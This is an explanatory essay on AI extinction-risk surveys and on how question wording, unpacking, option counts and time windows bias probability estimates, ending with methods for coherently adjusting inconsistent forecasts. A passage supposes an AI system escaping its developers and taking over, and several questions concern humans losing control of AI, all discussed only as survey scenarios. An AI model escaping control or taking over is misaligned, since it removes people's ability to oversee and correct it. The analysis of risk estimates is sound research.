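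A more recent survey asked about a shorter period and included every cause. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on AI safety and other existential risks, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34% and the median 25%. Because the question didn't mention AI, these figures can only be upper limits on the group's estimates of the risk from AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

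Ord's total for all causes was 1 in 6 over 100 years. The summit's window lies entirely inside Ord's, yet the summit's mean and median estimates are both higher, so the group was more pessimistic than Ord under any assumption about how the hazard varies over time. This assumes that the two questions cover the same outcomes, but some respondents pointed out that permanent disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe if human values survived. In that respect the summit question was wider than Ord's.

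#### More than 10% within the next decade

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* Some coverage changed the time window. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade", although the article itself has the correct wording. If "this decade" ends in December 2029, that window is a little over three years long, and a 10% risk over ten years at a constant hazard is only about 3.4% over that period. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no window, which makes the estimate look like the chance of this ever happening. This is less of a mistake,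 because his probability that it ever happens must be at least as high as his probability for the next decade.

Extending Hubinger's estimate to a century is much riskier than extending the others. The table shows each estimate over 100 years under two alternative assumptions, that the risk ends when the window does or that the hazard stays the same.

| Estimate | Window | Original figure | 100 years, no further risk | 100 years, constant hazard |
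|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, mean | 74 years | 34% | 34% | 43% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, mean | 50 years | 12% | 12% | 23% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 49 years | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Hubinger | 10 years | over 10% | over 10% | over 65% |

The summit figure changes by about a quarter, but Hubinger's could be more than six times as high. The risk could exceed even the last column's figures, because the hazard could rise. This might matter for Carlsmith, who gave a 35% chance that the dangerous systems would not be feasible by 2070. It matters less for the summit group, whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI that could automate over 90% of jobs by 2033. If the danger comes with that transition, most of it comes well before 2100, and the lower figure is the better guess.

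A constant hazard doesn't seem to fit Hubinger's view either, because it would put more than 1% of the risk in the first year. According to Outlook India, he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems that improve themselves. This suggests a hazard that starts low and rises as those systems arrive, though these views don't show what he expects after 2036.

His estimate still supports some comparisons. Extinction within the decade would also count as extinction by 2100, so his probability for 2100 must be above 10% too. That is more than three times the 3% median that AI experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It is also above the 10% median for all time in AI Impacts' 2024 wave, even though that question includes disempowerment. Comparing him with the 14.4% mean for 100 years would require knowing how far above 10% his estimate for the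 first decade is, and how likely he thinks a catastrophe is after that.

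## Finding out why the numbers conflict

The most awkward result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey is that the control question got a mean of 19.4%, while the general question, which seems to include it, got 16.2%. Different time windows can't explain this, because neither question has an end date, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanation is how people read questions and turn their impressions into numbers, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Some of the habits they found lead people to give a narrow question a higher probability than a broad one, while others lead people to give two different questions the same answer.

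### A specific story can seem more likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other group estimated the probability that the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen that year. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the estimate for both was more than three times as high.

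| Wider event | Narrower event | Wider | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland, and suspension | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California causes such a flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% |

All the figures are geometric means, and different people answered the two versions in each row. The respondents in the flood experiment were students.

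Tversky and Kahneman explain that the reversals occur because people can easily imagine how relations would break down after an invasion, but find it much harder to judge how likely the invasion and the breakdown are together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5% chance of an invasion and a 40% chance of a suspension of relations if it happens. The chance of both is 0.2%, but the 40% is more vivid, and a forecaster who starts from it and adjusts down may stop too early, leaving the estimate too high.

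Naming a cause doesn't always raise the estimate. In another experiment, 171 students ranked four possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. For half of them, the list included "killed one of his employees". The other half saw the same crime with a motive added, to stop the employee from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a cause tends to raise the estimate when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. They suspect that the oil effect was relatively small because a big drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

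AI Impacts' control question meets the first two conditions for anyone who takes the risk seriously. It is less certain to meet the third. The survey took place in autumn 2023, after two widely publicised open letters about AI safety, so respondents may already have been thinking about loss of control when they answered the general question. But Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

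The general question gives such people little to picture. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Of the three extinction questions, the control question comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it got the highest probabilities.

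Mathematical training may not have helped the respondents much. Tversky and Kahneman gave personality sketches to undergraduates, to graduate students who had taken statistics, and to doctoral students in decision science. When separate groups judged the narrow and wide descriptions, all three populations ranked the narrow one as more probable, to about the same degree. Training did help when people rated both descriptions side by side, and only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses got the order wrong. AI researchers in a split sample see only one of the questions, so they have little chance to apply their knowledge of probability.

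#### The narrower answer may be the better one

The forecasters who read about Poland may have given too high a number at 0.47%, or those who didn't may have given too low a number at 0.14% because they forgot one of the likelier routes to a crisis. A busy analyst can't go through every possible cause of a diplomatic break, and a reminder of a serious one is a good reason to raise an estimate.

The same doubt applies to the AI Impacts reversal. The control question may have inflated people's estimates with a gripping story, which would be a reason to distrust the 19.4%. Or it may have reminded them of a danger they had overlooked, in which case the 16.2% would be the less reliable figure.

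A less plausible innocent explanation is that respondents took the broader question to exclude the narrower one's extra detail. People may do this when they see a short and a long description together, reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the forecasting experiment could have done this, because each group saw only one statement. AI Impacts also showed each respondent only one of the extinction questions, so nobody had a reason to read "future AI advances" as "AI advances other than a loss of control".

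### Did respondents understand the question differently?

The best-known example of these reversals is a question about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single and outspoken. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, but 85% chose it. When another version described her only as a "31-year-old woman", nearly everyone got the order right.

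In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many of these people weren't reasoning badly. In everyday language, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and given her description, Linda is more believable as a feminist bank teller than as just a bank teller. The description would be pointless if the experimenter wanted a mathematical probability, so a cooperative listener looks for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

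They tested this on 18 students in Munich. After ranking the statements about Linda, each student had to explain the task to an imaginary person who didn't know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. In a second study, students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, so they had already used the description when they reached the probability question. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students thinking aloud.

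This is good evidence about a puzzle that asks people to rank statements, but it explains much less about surveys that ask for percentages. The forecasters in Istanbul chose from numerical categories, and "0.5%" is hard to read as a rating of how believable a story is. Tversky and Kahneman also got the effect without asking about probability. They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. One sequence was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the longer one, apparently because its proportion of greens was closer to the die's.

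#### Testing the dispute together

Hertwig's second objection concerned the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is a friend or a colleague, so some people might take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. That group would be wider than bank tellers alone, so a higher number for it would be correct.

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter with joint experiments, and Barbara Mellers collected the data as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) calls this an adversarial collaboration. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, or were both bank tellers and feminists. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are", followed by the second description, because it could hardly mean everyone in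 either group. He predicted that this phrase would eliminate the reversal, and Kahneman predicted that the reversal would remain.

| Experiment | Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | Both, using "and" | Both, using "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication, 2021 | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

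The first and third experiments favoured Kahneman, the second favoured Hertwig, and the two men still disagreed at the end. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically about a description when they see it alone, and that when they see it alongside other categories, they compare how well each one fits Linda.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people and no other categories, which should have favored Hertwig's prediction. The reversal was equally strong with both phrases, so an ambiguous "and" can't be the main reason for it. But they also described James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and asked how many men like him were Republicans and how many were both Republicans and artists. The estimates for both together were slightly lower than for Republicans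 alone. In the original experiments, James had produced a reversal with both phrases only when there were five other categories. Adding a detail that fits the description therefore doesn't always produce a reversal.

The AI Impacts control question avoids this ambiguity. Like the earthquake version of the flood question, it links the two events with "causing" instead of "and". If respondents misunderstood it, they more likely disagreed about what counts as a cause, or read it as a conditional question and gave the chance of catastrophe if humans can't control AI.

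The control group's mean could reach 19.4% even if only about a fifth of its members read the question as conditional. This assumes that the mean would have been 14% if everyone had read the question as intended, and that conditional readers answered 40% on average.

#### Recognising a misunderstanding

Tversky and Kahneman propose distinguishing errors of reasoning from misunderstood questions by how people react when the mistake is explained. People who reasoned wrongly will usually admit it and agree that they should have known better, while people who misunderstood the question tend to insist that they knew the right answer all along. A group of 24 doctors who had ranked an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom combined with a likely one were surprised and dismayed when they saw their answers, and didn't defend them.

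Researchers can check whether people misunderstood a question by having them sort cases, which doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. In October 1980, 93 people ranked how likely various results were for the tennis champion Björn Borg, supposing that he reached the next Wimbledon final. 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. To test whether the wording caused this, Tversky and Kahneman showed 56 other people possible sequences of won and lost sets and asked which results each sequence would satisfy. Almost all of them correctly counted a match in which Borg lost the first set and then won as a case of losing the first set, so they understood that the wide event included the narrow one.

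AI Impacts could test its own questions in the same way. Researchers would read short scenarios, such as one in which an AI system escapes its developers and takes over, and say which extinction questions cover each one. If many of them counted the takeover under the control question but not the general one, then respondents don't see the first question as part of the second, and their answers to the two wouldn't be contradictory.

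Asking the same respondents both questions gives weaker evidence than it seems to. According to Mellers and colleagues, Kahneman and Tversky tested the Linda problem in 1996 both this way and with separate groups. Most people who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers kept them in the right order, while separate groups that each estimated one number reversed them. If AI researchers also gave consistent answers when they saw both extinction questions, that would mean they could spot the connection. It wouldn't show whether they had raised the general answer or lowered the narrower one, unless the survey also recorded their first answer before showing them the second question.

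### Naming the parts of a risk

The forecasters may have overlooked Poland because the wide question didn't mention it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory on this idea in 1994, called support theory. It says that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, as opposed to an alternative B, is

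P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A stands for a general category and A₁ and A₂ are separate parts that together make up all of it, the theory adds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts of a risk, which is called unpacking, tends to bring more evidence to mind. Suppose the description "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 20 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has 80, so the judged probability is 20%. If the first description is unpacked into loss of control, with a support of 15, deliberate misuse, with 8, and everything else, with 5, its total support is 28. The judged probability rises to 28/108, or 26%, although the event is the same.

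Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death. The students gave natural causes as a whole a mean probability of 58%, but their estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) add up to 73%. They gave unnatural causes as a whole 32%, but their estimates for accidents (32%), homicide (10%) and other unnatural causes (11%) add up to 53%. A researcher who asked only about accidents and about unnatural causes as a whole would get 32% for both, and might wrongly conclude that the students thought homicide practically never happens.

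Unpacking can raise or lower an estimate, depending on which parts are named, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease. These weak examples seem to have drawn attention away from heart disease and cancer, which kill far more people. Similarly, a survey that unpacked AI risk into a few obscure accidents "or anything else" could get a lower estimate.

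The effect is easy to recognise if the survey includes a version that names parts without excluding anything. Before support theory existed, Tversky and Kahneman added such a version to the Linda problem, saying that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. This covers the same cases as "bank teller". Different people rated each statement on a scale from 1 to 9. The plain version got 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and the version that made her a feminist 4.5. Mentioning feminism therefore accounted for half of the difference between the plain and feminist versions, and asserting it accounted for the other half.

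A similar version of the general question would ask for the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, whether or not humans lose control of AI. If respondents answered about 19%, mentioning control would be enough to explain the reversal. If they answered about 16%, something specific to the control question would have to explain it.

Unpacking also makes it hard to add up the probabilities in a long list of risks. People might have overestimated each of Saeri and colleagues' 24 risks even if the categories hadn't overlapped. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though, superforecasters' medians for separate causes of extinction added up to less than half of their median for extinction from any cause. This doesn't refute support theory, since the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for any cause, but it means that no standard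 correction will work for every list of causes.

### The number of answer options

People's estimates also depend on how many options a question lists. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated this in five studies published in 2005. They suggest that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the options, then adjust too little for what they know. If a forecaster has to spread 100% over "rain" and "no rain", the starting point for rain is 50%. With "rain", "snow", "cloud" and "sun", it is 25%. Knowing more about a subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

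A pair of questions in the AI Impacts survey might show this effect. Every respondent got one of the extinction questions and a question about the long-run impact of machines that can do every task. For the long-run question, they divided 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extinction questions named only one outcome, so respondents were in effect choosing between yes and no.

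| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | General extinction question |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 5 | 2 |
| Answers | 2,704 | 1,321 |
| Mean | 9% | 16.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Share at 10% or more | 38% | 47% |

Human extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so the first column should have the higher numbers. Nearly everyone in the second column also answered the first question, so this time the result doesn't come from comparing separate groups.

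#### When the two answers are incoherent

The long-run question assumes that the machines will exist, so the pair isn't simply nested. Let H be that assumption, E an extremely bad outcome, and X extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. The 9% is P(E|H) and the 16.2% is P(X). The answers are incoherent if a respondent accepts two things:

- Given H, any case of X is also a case of E. This makes P(X|H) at most P(E|H).
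- AI is at least as likely to cause X if the machines exist as if they never do. This makes P(X) at most P(X|H), because P(X) is an average of P(X|H) and P(X|not H).

Together these imply that P(X) can't exceed P(E|H). If everyone accepted both and answered coherently, the mean answer to the extinction question would be at most 9%.

Someone who rejects the second statement could still give 9% and 16.2%, but only by believing that less capable AI is far more dangerous. The necessary probability of a catastrophe without the machines is (0.162 − 0.09 × P(H)) / (1 − P(H)):

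| Chance that the machines will ever exist | Necessary chance of AI catastrophe if they never exist |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | Over 100%, so impossible |

One reasonable argument for such a view is that AI could destroy humanity before machines can do every task. The assumption in the long-run question might then never come true, so the catastrophe would be included in the 16.2% but not in the 9%. Someone who expects an early catastrophe from AI weapons or engineered viruses could therefore defend the difference. But it is hard to believe that the average respondent thinks this way, especially as the survey's forecast was a 50% chance of such machines existing by 2047.

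The first statement is easier to doubt. The extinction question includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", while the long-run question gives extinction as its only example. A respondent who imagines people living comfortably under the rule of machines might call this disempowerment but classify it as "on balance bad", or even as one of the good outcomes, in which case the two answers wouldn't conflict.

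Grace and colleagues think the similar results might mean most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or disempowerment. The equal medians fit this, but the mean for extinction or disempowerment is 7.2 percentage points higher than the mean for all extremely bad outcomes, which should include them. The difference comes from the more pessimistic answers. Only one respondent in ten gave 25% or more to an extremely bad outcome, while the upper quartile for the control question appears to have been 30%, which would mean at least a quarter of that group gave 30% or more.

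#### Is the number of options responsible?

In a simple model of Fox and Clemen's idea, people's answers are a weighted average of an even split, with weight w, and their real belief b, with weight 1 − w. The answer is then 0.5w + (1 − w)b with two options and 0.2w + (1 − w)b with five. Setting these equal to the two means, 16.2% and 9%, gives a weight of 24% and a real belief of about 5.5%. So a single belief could produce both means if people are moderately drawn towards an even split.

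Two unknowns can be made to fit almost any two numbers, so this fit doesn't test the explanation. The model also can't describe every respondent, because with a weight of 24% nobody could answer less than 12% to a yes-or-no question, and the median answer was 5%. In a better version, most people would ignore the number of options, and about a quarter would have no firm view and divide the probability evenly, answering 50% to the extinction question and 20% to each of the five outcomes. AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can look for people who answered this way.

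Support theory offers a competing explanation for the same difference. The extinction question names none of the better futures, while the long-run question names four. Naming those four would have to almost double their combined support to lower an answer from 16.2% to 9% on its own.

Neither account fits the 2022 survey well. It used the same kind of question, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 14%, only 1.7 points below the 15.7% for the general extinction question. By 2023 the mean for an extremely bad outcome had fallen to 9%, while the extinction mean had hardly moved. If offering five options lowers answers by seven points, it should have done so in both years. The 2022 extinction group was small, with a standard error of 1.8 points, but a true gap of 7.2 points would still be about three standard errors from the observed gap. So the number of options probably explains at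 most part of the 2023 gap, unless something else in the survey changed how people used the five options.

The long-run question got the lowest mean of the four questions about catastrophe, although some critics had expected it to exaggerate the risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. Scientific American reports his view that almost any answer to a question that assumes such powerful machines could support alarming conclusions. His other criticism, that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, fits the results better, because people who had worked out their probabilities in detail would be less likely to change them when the question format changed.

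### Ignoring the time window

A missing difference can be as informative as a reversed one. In a study by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Daniel Kahneman, participants in a forecasting tournament estimated how likely the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad was to fall. Some had a window of three months and others one of six months. Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the results in their book *Superforecasting* (2015):

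| Forecasters | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Six months, at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column extends each group's three-month estimate to the longer window. Superforecasters' actual estimates for that window came close to this figure, while ordinary participants gave nearly the same answer for both windows. The ordinary participants seem to have answered an easier question with no time window, such as how insecure Assad's position looked.

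The forecasts of a 40% chance that Assad would fall within three months and a 41% chance within six don't break monotonicity, since the longer period has the higher probability. But they imply that if he survived the first three months, his chance of falling in the next three would be only (41 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 1.7%. Someone who gave him a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would be unlikely to think the risk would then drop so far.

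AI Impacts' 100-year and general questions had equal medians and means less than two points apart. This looks like the same neglect, but the implied belief, that nearly all of the risk falls in this century, is much more reasonable here. Someone who expects very capable AI to settle humanity's future within decades can consistently hold that belief.

Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose some of the 100-year group missed the last words of the question and answered as if it had no end date. Their mean would be 16.2%, the same as the general group's. If half of the group did this, the others must have averaged 12.6% for the overall mean to be 14.4%. If four-fifths did, the others must have averaged only 7.2%. The published means fit either case, but the first implies a risk after this century of about 4% and the second nearly 10%.

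Asking a third group about a much shorter window would help to tell the explanations apart. Few people think almost all of the risk from AI falls within the next ten years, so a ten-year mean close to 14% would be strong evidence that respondents neglect the window. The survey's milestone questions can't replace this group, because respondents gave their probabilities for all three windows together, which makes the windows hard to overlook.

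### Checks for the 2023 reversal

Each pattern has several possible causes, and most of the checks require a new question rather than a new calculation.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower question gets the higher number | Chance differences between groups | Compare the groups on a question that everyone answered |
| | Questions not nested as people read them | Have respondents sort cases under each question |
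| | Narrower question read as conditional | Ask separately for the condition and for the outcome given the condition |
| | Named cause makes a vivid story, or reminds people of a real danger | Mention the cause in the wider question without requiring it |
| Parts add up to more than the whole | Unpacking | Ask about the whole with its parts listed |
| | Overlapping parts | Ask for the probability that two of them happen together |
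| Event gets less when it is one of many options | Even splitting among options | Divide the other options differently and leave the event alone |
| | Different assumption or outcome | Ask both formats with identical wording |
| Different windows get the same number | Neglect of the window | Add a much shorter window |
| | Risk concentrated in the shorter window | Ask for the risk after that window, if it passes safely |

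We can rule out some causes of the gap between the control and general questions from their wording alone. Neither question has an end date, so the gap can't come from respondents ignoring the time window. Both ask for a single probability, so it can't come from a difference in the number of options either.

The public data allow a better check on chance than the standard errors do. Everyone received the question about long-run impact, so one can compare the control and general groups' answers to it. If the control group also gave more probability to an extremely bad outcome, it may have ended up with more worried people by chance. This check works best if respondents answered the long-run question first, because an extinction question could influence later answers. Reweighting the groups to have similar answers on the long-run question would then show how much of the 3.2-point gap remains.

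The remaining explanations predict much the same numbers, since a conditional reading, an unusual idea of what counts as a cause, a vivid story and a useful reminder would all raise the control group's mean. The extra high answers in that group fit a conditional reading especially well, because people who take the loss of control for granted would tend to give large probabilities. But a vivid story that mostly affected people who were already worried could also produce them.

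Asking respondents to sort cases would identify those who don't see the questions as nested, and asking separately about the condition would identify those who took it as given. Even with more questions, it would be hard to tell whether naming the cause gave people a vivid story or a useful reminder, because mentioning it in the wider question could do either. For the Istanbul forecasters, one could in principle collect many similar questions, wait a year and see which version came closer to the truth. We can't make that comparison for extinction, so we can't tell from the 2023 reversal whether the narrower question's 19.4% is too high or the wider question's 16.2% is too low.

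## Adjusting estimates that do not fit together

If the control question is nested in the general one, subtracting its 2023 mean (19.4%) from the general question's (16.2%) should give the probability that AI causes a catastrophe without humans losing control of it. The result is minus 3.2%, which is impossible. Anyone who needs usable figures has to change at least one of the means, even without knowing which one is wrong. Coherent adjustment changes a set of incoherent probabilities as little as possible so that they obey the rules of probability.

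### The nearest coherent answers

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within the century and a 5% chance of one ever. The usual measure of an adjustment is the sum of the squared changes. Raising the "ever" answer to 10% changes one number by 5 points, for a sum of 25, and lowering the century answer to 5% gives the same sum. Moving both answers to 7.5% changes each by 2.5 points, for a sum of 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5. No other coherent pair has a smaller sum, so 7.5% and 7.5% are the nearest coherent answers.

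The adjusted pair also has a lower total Brier score across the two questions, whatever happens.

| What happens | Error of 10% and 5% | Error of 7.5% and 7.5% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe this century | 0.90² + 0.95² = 1.71250 | 0.925² + 0.925² = 1.71125 | 0.00125 |
| Catastrophe later | 0.10² + 0.95² = 0.91250 | 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.86125 | 0.05125 |
| No catastrophe ever | 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.01250 | 0.075² + 0.075² = 0.01125 | 0.00125 |

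A graph shows why, with the century probability on the horizontal axis and the "ever" probability on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The respondent's pair lies just outside the triangle, below its diagonal edge. Moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to every point in the triangle, including the three corners. Whichever outcome occurs, the squared error falls by at least the squared length of the move, which here is 0.025² + 0.025², or 0.00125.

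Changing only one answer doesn't have this advantage. With 5% for both questions, the error is 1.805 if the catastrophe comes this century, which is larger than the error of the original answers. With 10% for both, it is 0.020 if no catastrophe ever comes, which is also larger.

The method works for additivity too. If someone gives 12% for this century, 7% for later centuries and 25% for ever, the parts add up to 6 points less than the total. The nearest coherent answers are 14%, 9% and 23%, each 2 points from the original.

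### What the theorem guarantees

Bruno de Finetti began the study of this link between coherence and squared error in work published in 1974, and Dennis Lindley extended it to other scoring rules in 1982. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version. It holds for every continuous proper scoring rule and has two parts:

- For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible case.
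- For a coherent set, no other set scores at least as well in every possible case.

The proof works the same way as the triangle argument, but each scoring rule has its own measure of distance. With the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent answers for the respondent above are both about 7.1%, the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of the odds for 10% and 5%. The choice of rule matters far more for tiny probabilities. If someone gives a 1% chance that the event happens within the century and a 0.01% chance that it ever happens, the nearest coherent answers are both about 0.5% with squared error and 0.1% with the logarithmic score.

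The theorem doesn't show which coherent set of estimates is best. In an example by Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 95% to an event and 55% to a wider event that contains it. Answers of 60% and 90% score better than the forecaster's in all three possible cases, and so do the nearest coherent answers, 75% and 75%. If only the wider event happens, 60% and 90% have the smaller error (0.37 against 0.625), but in the other two cases 75% and 75% do slightly better.

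The guarantee also covers only the total error, so an individual answer can get worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecast of 40% that a candidate wins by at least one percentage point and 50% that the same candidate wins by at least five. Adjustment makes both 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the total squared distance from them falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now five percentage points too high. Someone who needed only that forecast would be better off without the adjustment.

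### Putting group averages in order

Isotonic regression applies the same idea to averages that should be in order. It minimises the sum of squared changes, with more weight on the more reliable averages. For a series of nested time windows, it works like this:

1. List the averages from the narrowest question to the widest.
2. If two neighbours are out of order, replace both with their weighted average.
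3. Compare the merged value with the neighbours on either side, and merge again if necessary.
4. Stop when no neighbours are out of order.

Suppose four groups of equal size give mean probabilities of 8% for 10 years, 14% for 20 years, 11% for 50 years and 10% for all time. Averaging the 14% and 11% gives 12.5%. This is still above the 10% for all time, so all three estimates are replaced by their average, 11.7%. The 8% does not change.

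The AI Impacts questions don't form a single series like this. The general question is supposed to contain both of the others, but the control question also covers catastrophes after 100 years, and the 100-year question also covers catastrophes without a loss of control. So there are only two comparisons to make. The 100-year mean of 14.4% is already below the general mean of 16.2%. The control mean of 19.4% is above it, so those two merge:

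(1,321 × 16.2% + 661 × 19.4%) / 1,982 = 17.3%

The 100-year mean is still below the merged value, so the procedure stops. (If both narrower means had been too high, one would merge the higher one first, since this might raise the general figure enough to put the other in order.)

The estimates can also be weighted by precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error, instead of by number of respondents. This accounts for the control group's answers varying more, which means each answer gives slightly less information about the group's true mean.

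| 2023 question | Published mean | Adjusted, weighted by respondents | Adjusted, weighted by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.2% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Control | 19.4% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| 100-year | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

It is better to find the combined median by pooling the individual answers than by averaging the groups' medians. Averaging 5% and 10%, weighted by group size, gives 6.7%, a number that hardly any respondent would enter. About 48% of the combined 1,982 people gave at least 10%, so their median is below 10% and most likely 5%.

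Adjustment raises the probability of an AI catastrophe without a loss of control from minus 3.2% to exactly zero. That is coherent but hard to believe, because it rules out every catastrophe in which people deliberately use AI that they fully control. The respondent whose two answers were both adjusted to 7.5% has the same problem, since those answers leave no risk after this century. Adjustment stops once the contradiction is gone, so it always sets a negative difference to zero. An analyst who wants to know the size of the difference needs other evidence.

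When the same people answer every question, researchers can adjust each person's probabilities before averaging them, or average first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) finds that the results can differ. Suppose one person says 10% for the century and 5% for all time, and another says 10% and 25%. Their averages, 10% and 15%, are already coherent, so averaging first leaves nothing to adjust. Adjusting first changes the first person's answers to 7.5% each, and the averages become 8.75% and 16.25%. Adjusting first seems better here, because averaging first hides the first person's contradiction. With a split sample like AI Impacts', researchers can only average first, because nobody answered both questions.

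### Does adjustment make estimates more accurate?

A guaranteed reduction of 0.00125 in an error of 1.7 isn't worth much, so the case for adjustment depends on how well it works in practice.

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues describe an early experiment that asked college students for the probabilities of simple and complex weather events. No student's answers were coherent, but a computer search found coherent probabilities close to them. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, took up the harder problem of a panel whose members judge different but related events. They look for the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from all the panel's answers. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* interprets this set as the most likely set of coherent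 forecasts if the panel's answers are coherent forecasts plus random noise.

Researchers then began to use incoherence to decide whom to trust. Coherence weighting gives less influence to people whose answers need a larger adjustment. A common formula is

weight = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance to the nearest coherent answers and the analyst chooses β. With β = 5, the respondent who said 10% and 5% has a d of 0.035 and a weight of 0.84, compared with 1 for a coherent person. Someone who answers 50% for each of four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, has a weight of only 0.08.

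In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd and colleagues found that coherence weighting made group forecasts in sports and economics more accurate. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), by Wang and colleagues, used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by credibility gave significantly more accurate results than adjustment with equal weights. In this line of research, coherence weighting has improved group accuracy by more than 30% over a simple mean.

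#### Intelligence analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle with a calculable answer. A detained man belonged to one of four tribes, and the analysts estimated the probability of each, given the tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics were in it. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% in one group and 177% in another, which had used a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses.

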